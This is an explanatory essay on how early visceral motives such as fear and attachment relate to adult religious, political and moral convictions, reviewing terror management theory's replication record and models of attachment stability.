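# Early Visceral Motives and Later Explicit Ideologies in Human Value Formation

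## The layered picture and what it means for a motive to persist

Value formation is the process by which people come to hold the goals and convictions that guide their lives. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about how a person's earliest feelings relate to their later beliefs. A baby feels fear, hunger and the need for a caregiver years before it can state a religious creed, a politics or a moral philosophy. Those feelings may still underlie and shape the adult's convictions, or they may only have come earlier.

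For much of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that early learning lasts. Sears and Levy's *Childhood and Adult Political Development* reports that early studies of how children acquire political attitudes largely assumed a lasting influence and did not test for one directly. Psychoanalysis and theories of learning made the assumption seem natural, but critics challenged it in the 1970s. Several separate lines of research now address the wider question of whether early influences last, including work on fear of death, attachment, temperament and religious conversion. However, "the early motive persists" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

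### Visceral motives, values and ideologies

A visceral motive is a felt drive, such as fear, hunger, disgust or the need for a caregiver, that works without anyone putting it into words. The idea draws on the economist George Loewenstein's account of "visceral factors" in *Out of Control* (1996), which tries to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests. By definition, a visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. As a visceral factor grows stronger, relieving it crowds out nearly every other aim.

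A visceral motive can drive behavior without the person being aware of it. Loewenstein retells the case of a brain-surgery patient who had gained more than a hundred pounds since her operation. An examiner asked her at lunchtime whether she was hungry, and she said no. A few minutes later she pushed other patients aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When the examiner called her back and asked again, she still said no.

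Loewenstein separates visceral factors from tastes, the economist's word for preferences. A taste for barbecued chicken is information in memory about what one likes, and it survives a large meal. Hunger does not. Visceral factors rise and fall quickly with circumstances and imply no permanent change in the person, whereas tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection. (The two do feed each other: the smell of charcoal and sauce makes people who like the dish hungry, and eating it while hungry strengthens the liking.)

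A visceral motive such as fear can *persist* as a readiness to feel it again, even though the feeling itself comes and goes. For decades, a person may be frightened by certain cues more easily than other people are. This readiness goes beyond Loewenstein's definition, and researchers have to measure it indirectly. Attachment researchers, for instance, look for it in a person's working model, the learned expectation of how others will respond to need. The need for a caregiver also differs a little from Loewenstein's examples, which are mostly bodily drives, pains and emotions. However, Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, counts some social experiences as innately pleasant, such as protection and bonding, and abandonment as innately painful.

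A value is more abstract, and people can put it into words. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. He counts ten and arranges them by which ones conflict. The "conservation" values (security, conformity and tradition) conflict with the "openness to change" values (self-direction and stimulation). Power and achievement conflict with benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (care for everyone and for nature). Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and the pursuit of power and achievement. Samples from 67 countries fit this arrangement.

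Schwartz derives the ten basic values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of dealing with other people and the survival needs of groups. People put these needs and demands into words so that they can pursue them together. This derivation already resembles the layered picture in part. A study that finds that people who value security hold certain political views connects those views to a stated goal, but does not thereby show that a fear underlies them.

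Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes values from attitudes, traits, preferences and beliefs. An attitude is a judgement of a particular thing, such as a tax or a politician, while a value applies wherever it is relevant. A trait describes what someone is like. People may explain their conduct by citing a trait ("I'm shy"), but they justify it by citing a value, because a value can serve as a reason. A preference can exist without reasons, as tastes in food usually do, and a belief may concern a fact that doesn't guide how anyone lives.

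An explicit ideology is a set of religious, political or philosophical convictions that a person can state and defend. Scholars ordinarily use the term more loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Ideology* (1998) includes ideas that people hold unconsciously, and it records a pejorative sense in which ideology is distorted thought that props up domination. If unconscious attitudes were part of an ideology by definition, an unconscious fear could be part of it too, and we could not ask whether the fear underlies it. Using the pejorative sense would mean assuming from the start that the convictions are distorted. An ideology also needs some organisation, which a single belief does not have, and political scientists test for this by seeing how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others.

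### The usual order in a life

Attachment comes first. Infants usually settle on a particular caregiver in the second half of their first year, protest when that person leaves and calm down when the person comes back.

Children come to understand death later, and in parts. Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Children's and adults' understanding of death*, list five parts: all people die, all living things die, the dead do not come back, body and mind stop working, and death comes from a breakdown of the body. Children as young as five understand that death is inevitable and permanent. Most do not begin to understand that it applies to every living thing, or that body and mind stop working, until six or seven, and they usually do not understand the bodily causes of human death until eight to ten. *Children's understanding of death* (1984), a review of the older research, reports that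 most healthy children in modern urban-industrial societies come to understand permanence, universality and the end of functioning between the ages of five and seven. These ages vary somewhat with culture. In *British and Pakistani children's understanding of death*, Pakistani Muslim children understood that death is permanent earlier than either of two British groups.

Organised ideology develops mostly in adolescence. At eleven or twelve a child has only a vague idea of the political order, but by eighteen many have a stable one. *The Political Imagination of the Young Adolescent*, which draws on interviews, attributes the change to abstract thinking. Young adolescents picture institutions as persons, and they don't understand collective bodies and representation until towards the middle of adolescence. Sears and Levy cite similar research in which younger children want heavier punishments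 when a law is not working, while older ones suggest changing the law. Attitudes then take years to settle. Rekker, Keijsers and colleagues (2015), in *Political attitudes in adolescence and emerging adulthood*, followed 1,302 Dutch people between the ages of 12 and 31 and found that their views on economic equality and ethnic diversity became less extreme and more stable as they got older.

So the order is roughly caregiver, death, doctrine, though the stages overlap more than this suggests. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026), in *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood*, surveyed 228 children aged ten to twelve in North Carolina, along with 173 of their parents. Children who prioritized conformity, tradition and security held more conservative positions on a wide range of issues and supported Donald Trump and the Republican party more strongly, even after the researchers controlled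 for the parents' own values and politics. The parents were better educated than most Americans, so the result may not carry over to other families. These children's political views already have some structure, even though they are too young to have a political philosophy.

Children also encounter doctrine while they are still learning what death is. When Panagiotaki and colleagues interviewed 93 British children and 43 adults, many of the ten-year-olds combined biological facts with religious or spiritual ideas about the dead, more than younger children did. This tendency was associated with their parents' beliefs. Some moral thinking develops before either doctrine or an understanding of death. Sears and Levy report that children of three or four can already tell a moral rule from a convention. A child who draws that distinction before grasping that everyone dies cannot have based it on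 the fear of death, though that fear may influence the same person's creed in adulthood.

### One life, five readings

The layered picture is the claim that early visceral motives persist beneath later explicit ideologies and still influence them. The fact that the motives appear first does not establish this claim, because a motive can precede an ideology, and even cause it, without continuing to influence it.

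In an invented example, Marta grows up with a father who drinks and a mother who is warm one day and absent the next. At 19 she joins a strict religious movement that dictates what its members wear and eat and when they get up. She leaves at 26 and gives up its doctrines. At 40 she teaches philosophy and argues in print that a promise is binding no matter how hard it is to keep.

Marta's childhood may not explain her philosophy at all. She may have inherited a temperament that made her parents erratic and makes her rigid, or the movement may have recruited half the people on her corridor. Even if her unreliable home did help lead her to the movement, and the movement helped lead her to her philosophy, five different things might still be true of her at 40.

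**Origin only.** The early need for someone dependable helped to cause the conviction and no longer does anything. Rigoli's theory shows how this could come about. It has three levels: basic values, which are experiences that feel good or bad from birth; contextual values, which predict those experiences in particular settings; and ultimate values, which are general rules for living. A person chooses an ultimate value by asking which rule would best deliver good experiences across the settings that life is likely to bring. In Rigoli's simple worked example, this amounts to

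$$P(V \mid \text{reward}) \propto P(V)\sum_C P(C)\,P(\text{reward} \mid C, a_{V,C})$$

where $V$ is a candidate ultimate value, $P(V)$ is its appeal beforehand, $C$ is a setting and $a_{V,C}$ is what the value tells the person to do there. The example is Alexander the Great choosing among conquest, luxury and philosophy, which come out at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Alexander takes conquest, and from then on conquest is an end in itself. In the palace, drinking has a 0.6 chance of being rewarding and rallying the nobles only 0.4, but Alexander rallies the nobles.

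Marta may have done something similar at 19, when firm rules promised the safety she had never had, and may have cared about firm rules for their own sake ever since. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this independence of a motive from its source functional autonomy. Rigoli's equation implies it only if we also assume that the choice, once made, is permanent. If Marta redid the calculation every time her circumstances changed, the same equation would describe a conviction that still depends on the old need.

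The origin-only view, that an early motive produced a conviction but no longer sustains it, can be tested by changing the motive now and seeing whether the conviction changes too. If neither years of safety nor a bad fright changes Marta's view of promises, but a good counterexample does, then the origin-only view seems right. Any reliable change in the conviction with the need would count against it. The test's weakness is that it depends on finding no change, which could also happen because the fright was too mild or the measure too crude.

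If the motive persists as **support**, the conviction would weaken if the need were met. For example, Marta might marry someone entirely dependable and, over ten years, become less certain about promises without meeting any new argument against her conviction. If her conviction stayed just as firm, that would be evidence against support. One marriage would prove little either way, because marriage changes much more than a person's sense of safety. A proper test would compare many people whose circumstances changed with similar people whose circumstances did not.

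Schwartz describes something close to this pattern. People mostly give more weight to values they can easily act on, so workers with freedom in their jobs come to care more about self-direction. Security and power instead become more important when circumstances block them and less important when they are easy to attain, as we would expect of a conviction that rests on unmet need. But Schwartz also reports another explanation, from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, for why older people in much of the world put more weight on economic and physical security than the young do. Inglehart argues that people form such priorities in adolescence and largely keep them, so those who grew up poor and frightened still value security highly when they are old and comfortable. Schwartz adds that safety may also matter more as strength declines. A single survey showing that older people care more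 about security fits all of these explanations. Researchers could distinguish a lasting effect of early hardship from an effect of present need only by following the same people as their circumstances change.

The limited evidence on how changing circumstances affect values is mixed. Steinert cites one study in which young Europeans placed more value on security and tradition after the global financial crisis, and another that found no significant effect of the fall of communism on people's values in Central and Eastern Europe, even five or six years later.

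**Selection.** The early motive may have little effect on how firmly Marta believes but a large effect on what she believes, by steering her towards doctrines with fixed rules. Neither the movement nor her account of promising allows exceptions, which suggests selection, but two choices are limited evidence. A better test would be to give people with childhoods like hers several unfamiliar doctrines, with equally good arguments for each, and see whether they pick the strict ones more often than other people do. If their choices depended only on the quality of the arguments, or on which doctrine they met first, that would be evidence against selection. Selection also requires that the motive still guides her choices. If it guided her choice at 19 and none since, the right reading is origin only.

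Two of the studies of young people bear on this indirectly. The North Carolina children's values predicted their politics over and above their parents' views. *The dynamics of political identity and issue attitudes in adolescence*, another study of 1,302 Dutch youths, found that they adopted political identities to fit attitudes they already held more than they adjusted their attitudes to fit an identity. Something already in the young person does seem to guide their politics. But both studies measured stated values and attitudes, and neither shows that a fear or an early need lies behind them.

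**Residue.** Marta has not believed the movement's teaching for fourteen years, but she still feels a flicker of guilt when she eats something it forbade, and she still sorts strangers into insiders and outsiders when she meets them. Feelings can conflict with judgement in this way. Loewenstein gives the example of people with phobias, who know that the feared object is harmless but cannot act on that knowledge. To show residue, researchers would compare former members with similar people who never joined, and look for guilt or sorting that only the former members show and that their present convictions do not call for.

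When old and new ways of thinking coexist, one has to know which came first before concluding that the early one has persisted. The British ten-year-olds' mixture of biology and heaven was more common in older children than in younger ones, so for many of them the supernatural part was probably newer, though it could easily be mistaken for a lingering childish belief. Residue is also the weakest kind of persistence, because something early can last without influencing the later ideology. Marta's guilt about food, for example, may have no effect on her views on promising, in which case only half of the layered picture holds.

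A motive may also persist by **return**, when an old response that may have been absent for years comes back under threat, after a lapse of time or in a different setting. Marta, waiting for a biopsy result, finds herself saying the movement's prayers and wanting someone to tell her what to do. This counts as return only if someone has established that the response was gone in calm conditions, and if what comes back is recognisably the old response. If she merely panicked as anybody might, or fell back on her philosophy, that would count against return. Loewenstein's account predicts that strong fear will push aside most other aims in anyone, with or without a childhood like Marta's. Steinert mentions that security and tradition briefly became more important to Finnish students after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That shows values changing under threat, but not that the students were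 going back to something they had felt as children.

Several of these may be true of Marta at once. Her need for dependable people might have steered her towards her conviction and also support it now, while her guilt about food lingers separately. "Origin only" is the one possibility that rules out the others, and it does so only for a particular motive and conviction.

Asking her reveals little, because on any of the five readings she would sincerely say that she holds her view because of the arguments. Loewenstein holds that people underweigh or even ignore their past visceral states, so at 40 she is a poor judge of how frightened she was at 19. If she instead traces her view to her father, she may have got that explanation from a book about attachment. It would help to change the motive while leaving the arguments alone, then see whether her conviction changes. Psychologists cannot change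 an adult's childhood, but they can remind people that they will die, a procedure called mortality salience, and they have done so in many experiments.

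## Fear of death as a support for worldviews

Terror management theory holds that people cling to a religion, a nation or a moral code partly because it protects them from the terror of knowing they will die. It implies that these convictions would weaken without the fear. An experimenter can remind someone of death in a few minutes, so psychologists have tested the theory hundreds of times. For about twenty years, the published results seemed to support it strongly, but larger and stricter studies have since found much less support.

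### From Becker's argument to a testable theory

The argument that worldviews help people manage their fear of death comes from the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who wrote in the 1960s and 1970s. As Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) summarise it in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, human intelligence lets people see that they are vulnerable and will certainly die, and this knowledge could paralyse them with terror. Shared worldviews evolved alongside that intelligence, and a culture could survive only if its worldview kept the terror manageable. A worldview does this by giving the universe order and meaning and by offering either literal immortality, such as heaven, or symbolic immortality, such as belonging to a nation that will outlast its members.

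People get this protection from their culture only if they live up to its standards, so they need both faith in its worldview and a sense that they measure up to it. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned the argument into a psychological theory in 1986, in an article about why people need self-esteem, which in the theory means this sense of measuring up. They call faith and self-esteem together an anxiety buffer, to which attachment researchers later added close relationships. People have to maintain the buffer constantly, because the news keeps reminding them of death and people with other beliefs remind them that their own worldview may be wrong. Agreement from others restores their confidence.

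Fear of death develops later than a child's earliest motives because, unlike a simpler fear of harm, it requires understanding that death is permanent.

The theory yields three hypotheses. The mortality salience hypothesis is that people who have just been thinking about their own death will defend their worldview more strongly. The anxiety-buffer hypothesis is that people whose self-esteem or faith has just been boosted will feel less anxious when something threatens them. The death-thought accessibility hypothesis is that an attack on someone's worldview or self-esteem will make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. Most of the dispute concerns the mortality salience hypothesis.

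In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues proposed that people respond to a reminder of death in stages. They first push the thought away. Once something distracts them, they stop suppressing it, and thoughts of death come easily again, though not as the focus of attention. Worldview defence rises only then, so many experimenters put an unrelated task between the reminder and the measurement. This prediction is distinctive because the effect of an ordinary reminder should fade with time, while the effect of a death reminder should grow.

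Reminders of death do not seem to frighten people. *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) reports the first six experiments. In one, judges recommended especially harsh bonds for a prostitute after thinking about their own death. The reminders had no measurable effect on mood or physiological arousal. Defenders of the theory can reply that the buffer keeps people from feeling the fear. But the researchers did not detect any felt fear, and inferred the fear from the defence that it is supposed to cause.

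### A classic experiment

In the first of their three 1990 experiments, Greenberg and colleagues told 46 American psychology students from Christian families that the study was about how people form impressions of each other. The students sat in separate cubicles and filled in personality and attitude questionnaires. For half of them, the packet ended with two extra questions, which asked what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought of their own death aroused. All the students then read questionnaires supposedly completed by two other students, one Christian and one Jewish, and rated both students. To keep the ratings anonymous, they sealed them in an envelope and dropped it in a box.

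The main measure was the sum of six ratings, including how intelligent the person seemed and how much the student would like working with them. A higher score meant a better opinion of the person.

| Person rated | Reminded of death | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 30.25 | 27.73 |
| Jewish | 26.46 | 28.86 |

Without a reminder of death, the students liked the Jewish student slightly more than the Christian, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the reminder, they preferred the Christian by almost four points. If the reminder had no effect, a shift this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

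The students also rated each person on twenty traits, such as honesty and arrogance, but there the same pattern fell just short of statistical significance. They rated the Jewish student significantly below the Christian only if they had been reminded of death and had read the Christian's file first. In the second experiment, the reminder made people harsher towards someone who disagreed with them, but only if they scored high on authoritarianism. In the third, it made Americans warmer towards a person who praised their country and colder towards a person who criticised it.

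One earlier finding does favour the theory over the idea that thinking about death puts people in a bad mood. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that reminding people of death turned them against the prostitute only if they already disapproved of prostitution, and did not affect their opinion of things unrelated to their worldview.

### The replications

Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, wanted to know whether a replication works better when the original researchers help to design it. They needed a finding that would probably replicate, and they chose one from Greenberg's 1994 article, in which Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the author of a pro-American essay to the author of an anti-American one. According to a post by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), also called *Many Labs 4*, a random half of 21 American labs designed their own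 version from the published article, without expert advice. The rest followed a protocol the team had developed with several of the original authors.

Neither group of labs found the effect, so Klein and colleagues could not assess the value of expert advice. The published analysis covers 17 labs and 1,550 participants after exclusions. The difference between people who wrote about death and people who wrote about watching television was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues concluded that either the 1994 finding was a false positive, nobody fully understands the conditions it needs, or those conditions no longer exist.

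The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original authors had said beforehand that they would not run the study then. Praise of America might not have reassured a student dismayed by the election result. That is a reasonable worry about this one test, but an effect that disappears in an election year cannot explain much about why people hold their convictions.

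A second objection concerned the analysis. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski argued in 2020 that the team's own plan required at least 40 people per condition in each lab. When they excluded the smaller labs, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. Chatard's selection left seven labs and 699 people, or 225 people when limited to white, American-born participants who identified strongly with their country. As the criteria tightened, the estimated effect rose from 0.08 to 0.14 to 0.18, as the theory predicts. But all three intervals included zero, and the Bayes factors ranged from about 2 to 1 against an effect to 1.3 to 1 in favour, which is very weak evidence.

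The rise also disappeared when Hoogeveen and colleagues applied the same criteria to every lab, which gave estimates of 0.01, −0.04 and 0.05. In the largest of these datasets, with 2,211 people, the results were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if every lab had the same positive effect. The researchers tried 45 defensible ways of choosing whom to include, and only two favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

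Other attempts to replicate these effects have failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments on patriotism, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and the other with 784 Americans online. FORRT's *Culturally Divergent Responses to Mortality Salience*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a 2011 study that claimed people from different cultures respond differently to reminders of death. When Talhelm repeated the study in 2020, the difference between cultures was not significant, and the averages differed in the opposite direction from the original.

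One large replication did succeed, but it tested an earlier step in the sequence. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death makes people think about death, and whether a delay strengthens or weakens the effect. About 3,400 students (after exclusions) at 22 labs in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel. In one version of the task, they completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death, such as "COFF _ _" ("coffin" or "coffee").

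Students who had written about death produced 0.17 more death words on this task, or about one extra word for every six people. Among them, those who had read about the hotel produced 0.20 fewer than those who had not. A second word task showed the same pattern. If people first suppressed thoughts of death and the thoughts came back later, the delay should have increased the count. Steinman and Updegraff's 2015 meta-analysis had found that longer delays did increase it. The newer result deserves more weight, because Rife and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and reported the results from every lab. Still, all their participants were students, and they started collecting data in spring 2020, when the pandemic may have made the dental-pain group think about death too.

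Together, the two large projects suggest that reminding people of death slightly increases their thoughts of it but has little or no effect on how they defend their worldview. Rife and colleagues point out that the link to worldview defence may be real but a writing task too weak to trigger it. Neither project measured both steps in the same people, so the question remains open. But the weaker the writing task is assumed to be, the harder it is to explain why the same task worked so well on a few dozen students in 1990.

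### How large an effect, and how many people

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Journals prefer positive results, so a simple average of published studies exaggerates the effect. The reviewers corrected for this in several ways and got conflicting results. One method gave an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations (r = .18), and another gave a slightly negative average. They concluded that at least some of the studies had found a real effect, but that effects varied enormously, most studies were too small, and many individual findings were probably spurious. They advised future researchers to plan for r = .18 and to follow expert guidance strictly.

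Planning for r = .18 takes many more people than the early experimenters used. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the standard approximation is

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.18)}\right)^2+3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.182}\right)^2+3 \approx 240$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success, and artanh is a transformation that makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly constant. That means about 120 people in each of two groups. The classic experiment had 46 people in total. Rife and colleagues mention one early study with 32 and another with 17, and Chen and colleagues put the average at around 28 per group.

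With 28 people per group, a study would detect an effect this size only about 27% of the time. It would also exaggerate any effect it detected, because the groups must differ by at least 0.54 standard deviations for the result to be significant. These inflated results made small samples look adequate, which helps explain how the literature went wrong. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher put the average effect at 0.82, and about 25 people per group would be enough to detect an effect that large.

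In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a narrower set of studies, on whether people reminded of death follow whichever social norm they have just had in mind. The average of 64 effects was 0.34 before correction for bias, and the corrected estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

The harshest reading of Chen's data comes from z-curve, a method that scores each significant result by the strength of its evidence and examines the distribution of scores. If the studies were large enough to detect the effects they tested, many scores should lie well above the threshold for significance. Scores crowded just above it mean that the studies were probably weak and that many failures probably went unreported. Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, estimate that a study in this field had on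 average only an 8% chance of a significant result, with an interval from 5% to 17%, when chance alone would give 5%. They calculate that as many as 57% of the significant findings could be false positives, with an interval from 26% to 100%.

However, these percentages are only upper limits on the share of findings that could be false. Soto and Schimmack also estimate that 19% of the significant studies would succeed again if the same researchers repeated them exactly with new participants. The interval for that estimate is 12% to 25%, which excludes 5%, so some of the effects are probably real. *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, uses the same kind of analysis but concludes much more bluntly that the whole literature offers no credible evidence.

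Schimmack also has an explanation for why Chen's methods disagreed. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) shows that the analyses of effect size and statistical power used two differently coded sets of results, and that the methods largely agree when given the same set. Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* also reports a coding error in the effect sizes. Some results were F-values, which in a comparison of two groups are the squares of the t-values the calculation needed, but the coding treated them as t-values. With the other set of results, the average effect falls to about 0.17 standard deviations and most of the variation between studies disappears. Schimmack helped invent z-curve and has an interest in showing that it works, but Chen and colleagues shared their data, so others can check the correction.

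If the correction is right, r = .18 is about double the true effect, and a proper test needs around 970 people, not 240. Many Labs 4 also fits the lower figure better, since the upper end of its interval was 0.17, well below 0.36. A small effect in some settings is still possible, but a strong and general one is very hard to reconcile with these results.

### Death, or something else

Even where a reminder of death does change people's judgements, it may do so because thinking about dying makes people uncertain. In 2001 McGregor and colleagues reported that people hardened their opinions after thinking about a personal dilemma unrelated to death. On this view, conviction relieves doubt, and death is just one of many things people feel unsure about.

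Another explanation is loss of meaning. According to the meaning maintenance model, people want their experience to make sense, and when something violates their expectations they reaffirm whatever beliefs are available. *Searching for answers in an uncertain world*, by Randles, Benjamin and colleagues, also tests this model. In an experiment that Proulx and Heine published in 2008, one experimenter replaced another without the participants noticing, and the participants then reaffirmed their moral views much as people supposedly do after thinking about death. Steven Heine, who helped devise the model in 2006 (Heine Lab, *Publications*), is also the senior author of Chen's review. The review's cautious support for some mortality salience effects is a little more persuasive because its team included a rival theorist. But the evidence for the rival theories comes largely from the same period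 and the same kind of experiment, so it deserves the same suspicion.

Some evolutionary psychologists suggest a third possibility, that people in danger need allies and speaking up for the group's norms is an easy way to show loyalty. A reminder of death would then work as a sign of danger, and so might the thought of being robbed or left alone. The sealed envelopes in the 1990 experiment are slight evidence against this, because nobody could win allies with an anonymous rating. But frightened people might side with their group out of habit, even when nobody is watching.

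The choice of control group determines which of these explanations an experiment can rule out. A control group that writes about television, as in Many Labs 4, rules out none of them. Writing about dental pain is unpleasant, so it can rule out the explanation that any unpleasant thought has the same effect, but it can't rule out uncertainty or loss of meaning because it doesn't make life seem uncertain or meaningless. Delay was supposed to distinguish the effects of thinking about death from those of other threats, but in Rife's study it had the opposite effect from the one the theory predicts.

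All three rivals are compatible with the layered picture, since they agree that a need can strengthen a conviction and disagree about which need. The need for allies resembles an infant's need for a caregiver more than the fear of death does, so the layered picture might be better supported if terror management theory were wrong about death.

### What a perfect replication would show

Suppose a flawless future study tests 5,000 people in twenty countries and compares the thought of death with equally disturbing thoughts about uncertainty, meaninglessness and isolation. Suppose it finds that only the thought of death makes people defend their worldview, and that it does so every time.

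The experiment would then have shown that thinking about death strengthens people's defence of their worldview for at least a few minutes. This would establish only half of a momentary support relation, because adding fear does not test what would happen if the fear went away. Fear can strengthen a belief that would persist without it. The usual measures of conviction are also indirect. The Christian students in 1990 changed their opinions of two strangers, but their ratings do not show whether they believed in God more firmly than before.

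The result would also not show that fear led anyone to adopt a particular worldview. According to terror management theory, people get their beliefs largely from parents, teachers, religious leaders and friends, and fear then gives them a reason to hold on to those beliefs. The theory predicts that a frightened Christian will defend Christianity and a frightened patriot will defend the nation. It explains much less about selection, that is, why one person became devout and another patriotic.

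The experiment would not connect the fear to childhood either. Random assignment spreads happy and unhappy childhoods evenly across the groups, so the experimenters can attribute the difference to the reminder, but comparing the groups cannot show what childhood contributed. After writing about her own death, Marta, the philosopher with the unreliable parents, might be harsher on a colleague who defends breaking promises. So might someone who grew up in a dependable home, or someone who never thought about death before the age of 45. To trace the effect to an early motive, researchers would need to know what these people were like as children, preferably from observations made at the time.

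## Attachment and the move from caregiver to worldview

Attachment researchers have followed some people from infancy into their late twenties and can compare how a parent treated a child with how the grown child feels about other people. According to attachment theory, people carry expectations formed with their first caregivers into later relationships. Some psychologists also argue that a religion or a nation can take over part of the caregiver's role. There is fairly good evidence that early care has a small effect on adult relationships, but much weaker evidence that it affects people's convictions.

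### Attachment in infants and adults

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants are born with an attachment system that makes them cry, reach and cling to keep a protective adult close. *Mental Representations of Attachment Security* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2005) summarises his reasoning that young primates were more likely to survive if they stayed near an adult, because they could not yet feed or defend themselves. A threat activates the system, and once comfort quiets it, the child goes back to exploring. Bowlby thought the system mattered most in early childhood but stayed active for life.

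The psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised the Strange Situation to study attachment. A child of about one plays in an unfamiliar room for about twenty minutes while the mother and a stranger come and go. The mother leaves twice, and observers pay most attention to what the child does when she comes back. Secure infants may have cried, but they go to her, calm down and start playing again. Avoidant infants ignore her or turn away. Anxious infants want to be held but stay upset, and some push her away angrily.

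From many such episodes at home, a child builds a working model of how others will respond to need. Mikulincer and Shaver describe the secure version as a kind of script: if I am in trouble I can go to someone, that person will probably help, I will feel better, and then I can get on with what I was doing. People revise their working models as they meet friends and partners. They also hold several at once, so an adult may expect kindness from a sister and coldness from a father.

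Researchers usually measure adult attachment with questionnaires that score people on two scales. Attachment anxiety is worry that others will not be there when needed ("I worry about being abandoned"). Attachment avoidance is distrust of closeness and a wish to keep some emotional distance ("I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down"). Psychologists call people secure if they score low on both, preoccupied if they score high only on anxiety, dismissing if they score high only on avoidance, and fearful if they score high on both. These labels describe ranges of scores rather than separate types of person, and most people score somewhere near the middle.

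Mikulincer and Shaver also explain how the two kinds of insecurity might arise. A frightened person in effect checks whether someone is available to help. If nobody is, what the person does next depends on whether asking still seems worth trying. A child whose appeals sometimes work learns to make them louder and to watch for signs of rejection, which produces anxiety, while a child whose appeals never work learns to stop making them, which produces avoidance. On this account, Marta, the invented philosopher whose mother was warm one day and absent the next, should have grown up anxious.

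Adults behave in ways that fit their scores on attachment questionnaires. In a 1992 experiment that Mikulincer and Shaver describe, researchers told people they were about to undergo a frightening procedure and then secretly watched them with their romantic partners. Secure people turned to their partners for comfort more readily than insecure people did.

### Whether early attachment lasts

If later relationships keep revising a working model, the infant's version may or may not survive. Fraley (2002), in *Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood*, tested two accounts of what happens to it. In the revisionist model, new experience overwrites the early pattern. In the prototype model, the early pattern remains beneath the revisions and keeps influencing the person. One simple equation can express both:

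$$A(t) = s\,A(t-1) + p\,A(0) + e$$

Here $A(0)$ is a person's security in infancy and $A(t)$ is their security $t$ steps later, where a step might be a year or two. The number $s$ is the share of the previous score that carries over, $p$ is the direct and constant pull of infancy, and $e$ is whatever is new. The revisionist model sets $p = 0$. If the scores have a variance of 1 at every step, the correlation between infancy and step $t$ is

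$$r(t) = s^t + p\,\frac{1-s^t}{1-s}$$

The following figures use $s = 0.7$ purely as an illustration.

| Steps since infancy | Revisionist ($p = 0$) | Prototype ($p = 0.12$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .70 | .82 |
| 5 | .17 | .50 |
| 10 | .03 | .42 |
| 20 | less than .01 | .40 |

After ten steps, infant attachment predicts almost nothing about the adult under the revisionist model, but it still predicts a fair amount under the prototype model, where the correlation never drops below .40. For attachment itself, then, infancy starts the process and later stops mattering under the revisionist model, while its influence persists in some form under the prototype model.

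People can still change under the prototype model. With $s = 0.7$, only about 3% of the security someone gains from one good year remains ten steps later. But a dependable marriage that adds 0.3 at every step eventually raises the person's security by 0.3/(1 − 0.7), or one standard deviation, and keeps it there while the marriage lasts.

Fraley fitted the prototype and revisionist models to pooled results from long-term studies. Attachment security was moderately stable over the first 19 years of life, and the prototype model explained the pattern best. A later pooled analysis of 127 papers, covering more than 21,000 attachments, gives that model less support. The correlation between two measurements was .39 overall, but there was no significant stability over intervals longer than fifteen years. The revisionist model predicts this result, but it could also occur if the correlation had levelled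 off at a value too low for the few very long studies to detect.

One study that did begin in infancy, *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood*, classified 50 people twice, about twenty years apart. Eight of the 18 whose mothers had reported serious misfortunes, such as a parent's psychiatric disorder or abuse by a family member, changed classification, compared with seven of the other 32. The published result is significant at the 5% level, but a standard two-sided test on those counts gives a probability of about 9%, so the role of misfortune is less certain than it looks. Two measurements also can't decide between the models, because a single correlation could come from a high $s$ with no $p$ or from a lower $s$ with some $p$.

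Three later studies measured people repeatedly and favoured the prototype model, but none began in infancy. *An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* followed 157 children for six years from about age 11, and found the same result with a questionnaire and a storytelling task. Jones, Fraley and colleagues, in *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence*, followed 176 adolescents for five years from an average age of 14. *Developmental processes across the first two years of parenthood* followed 162 first-time mothers, mostly in their twenties and with low incomes, until their children were two.

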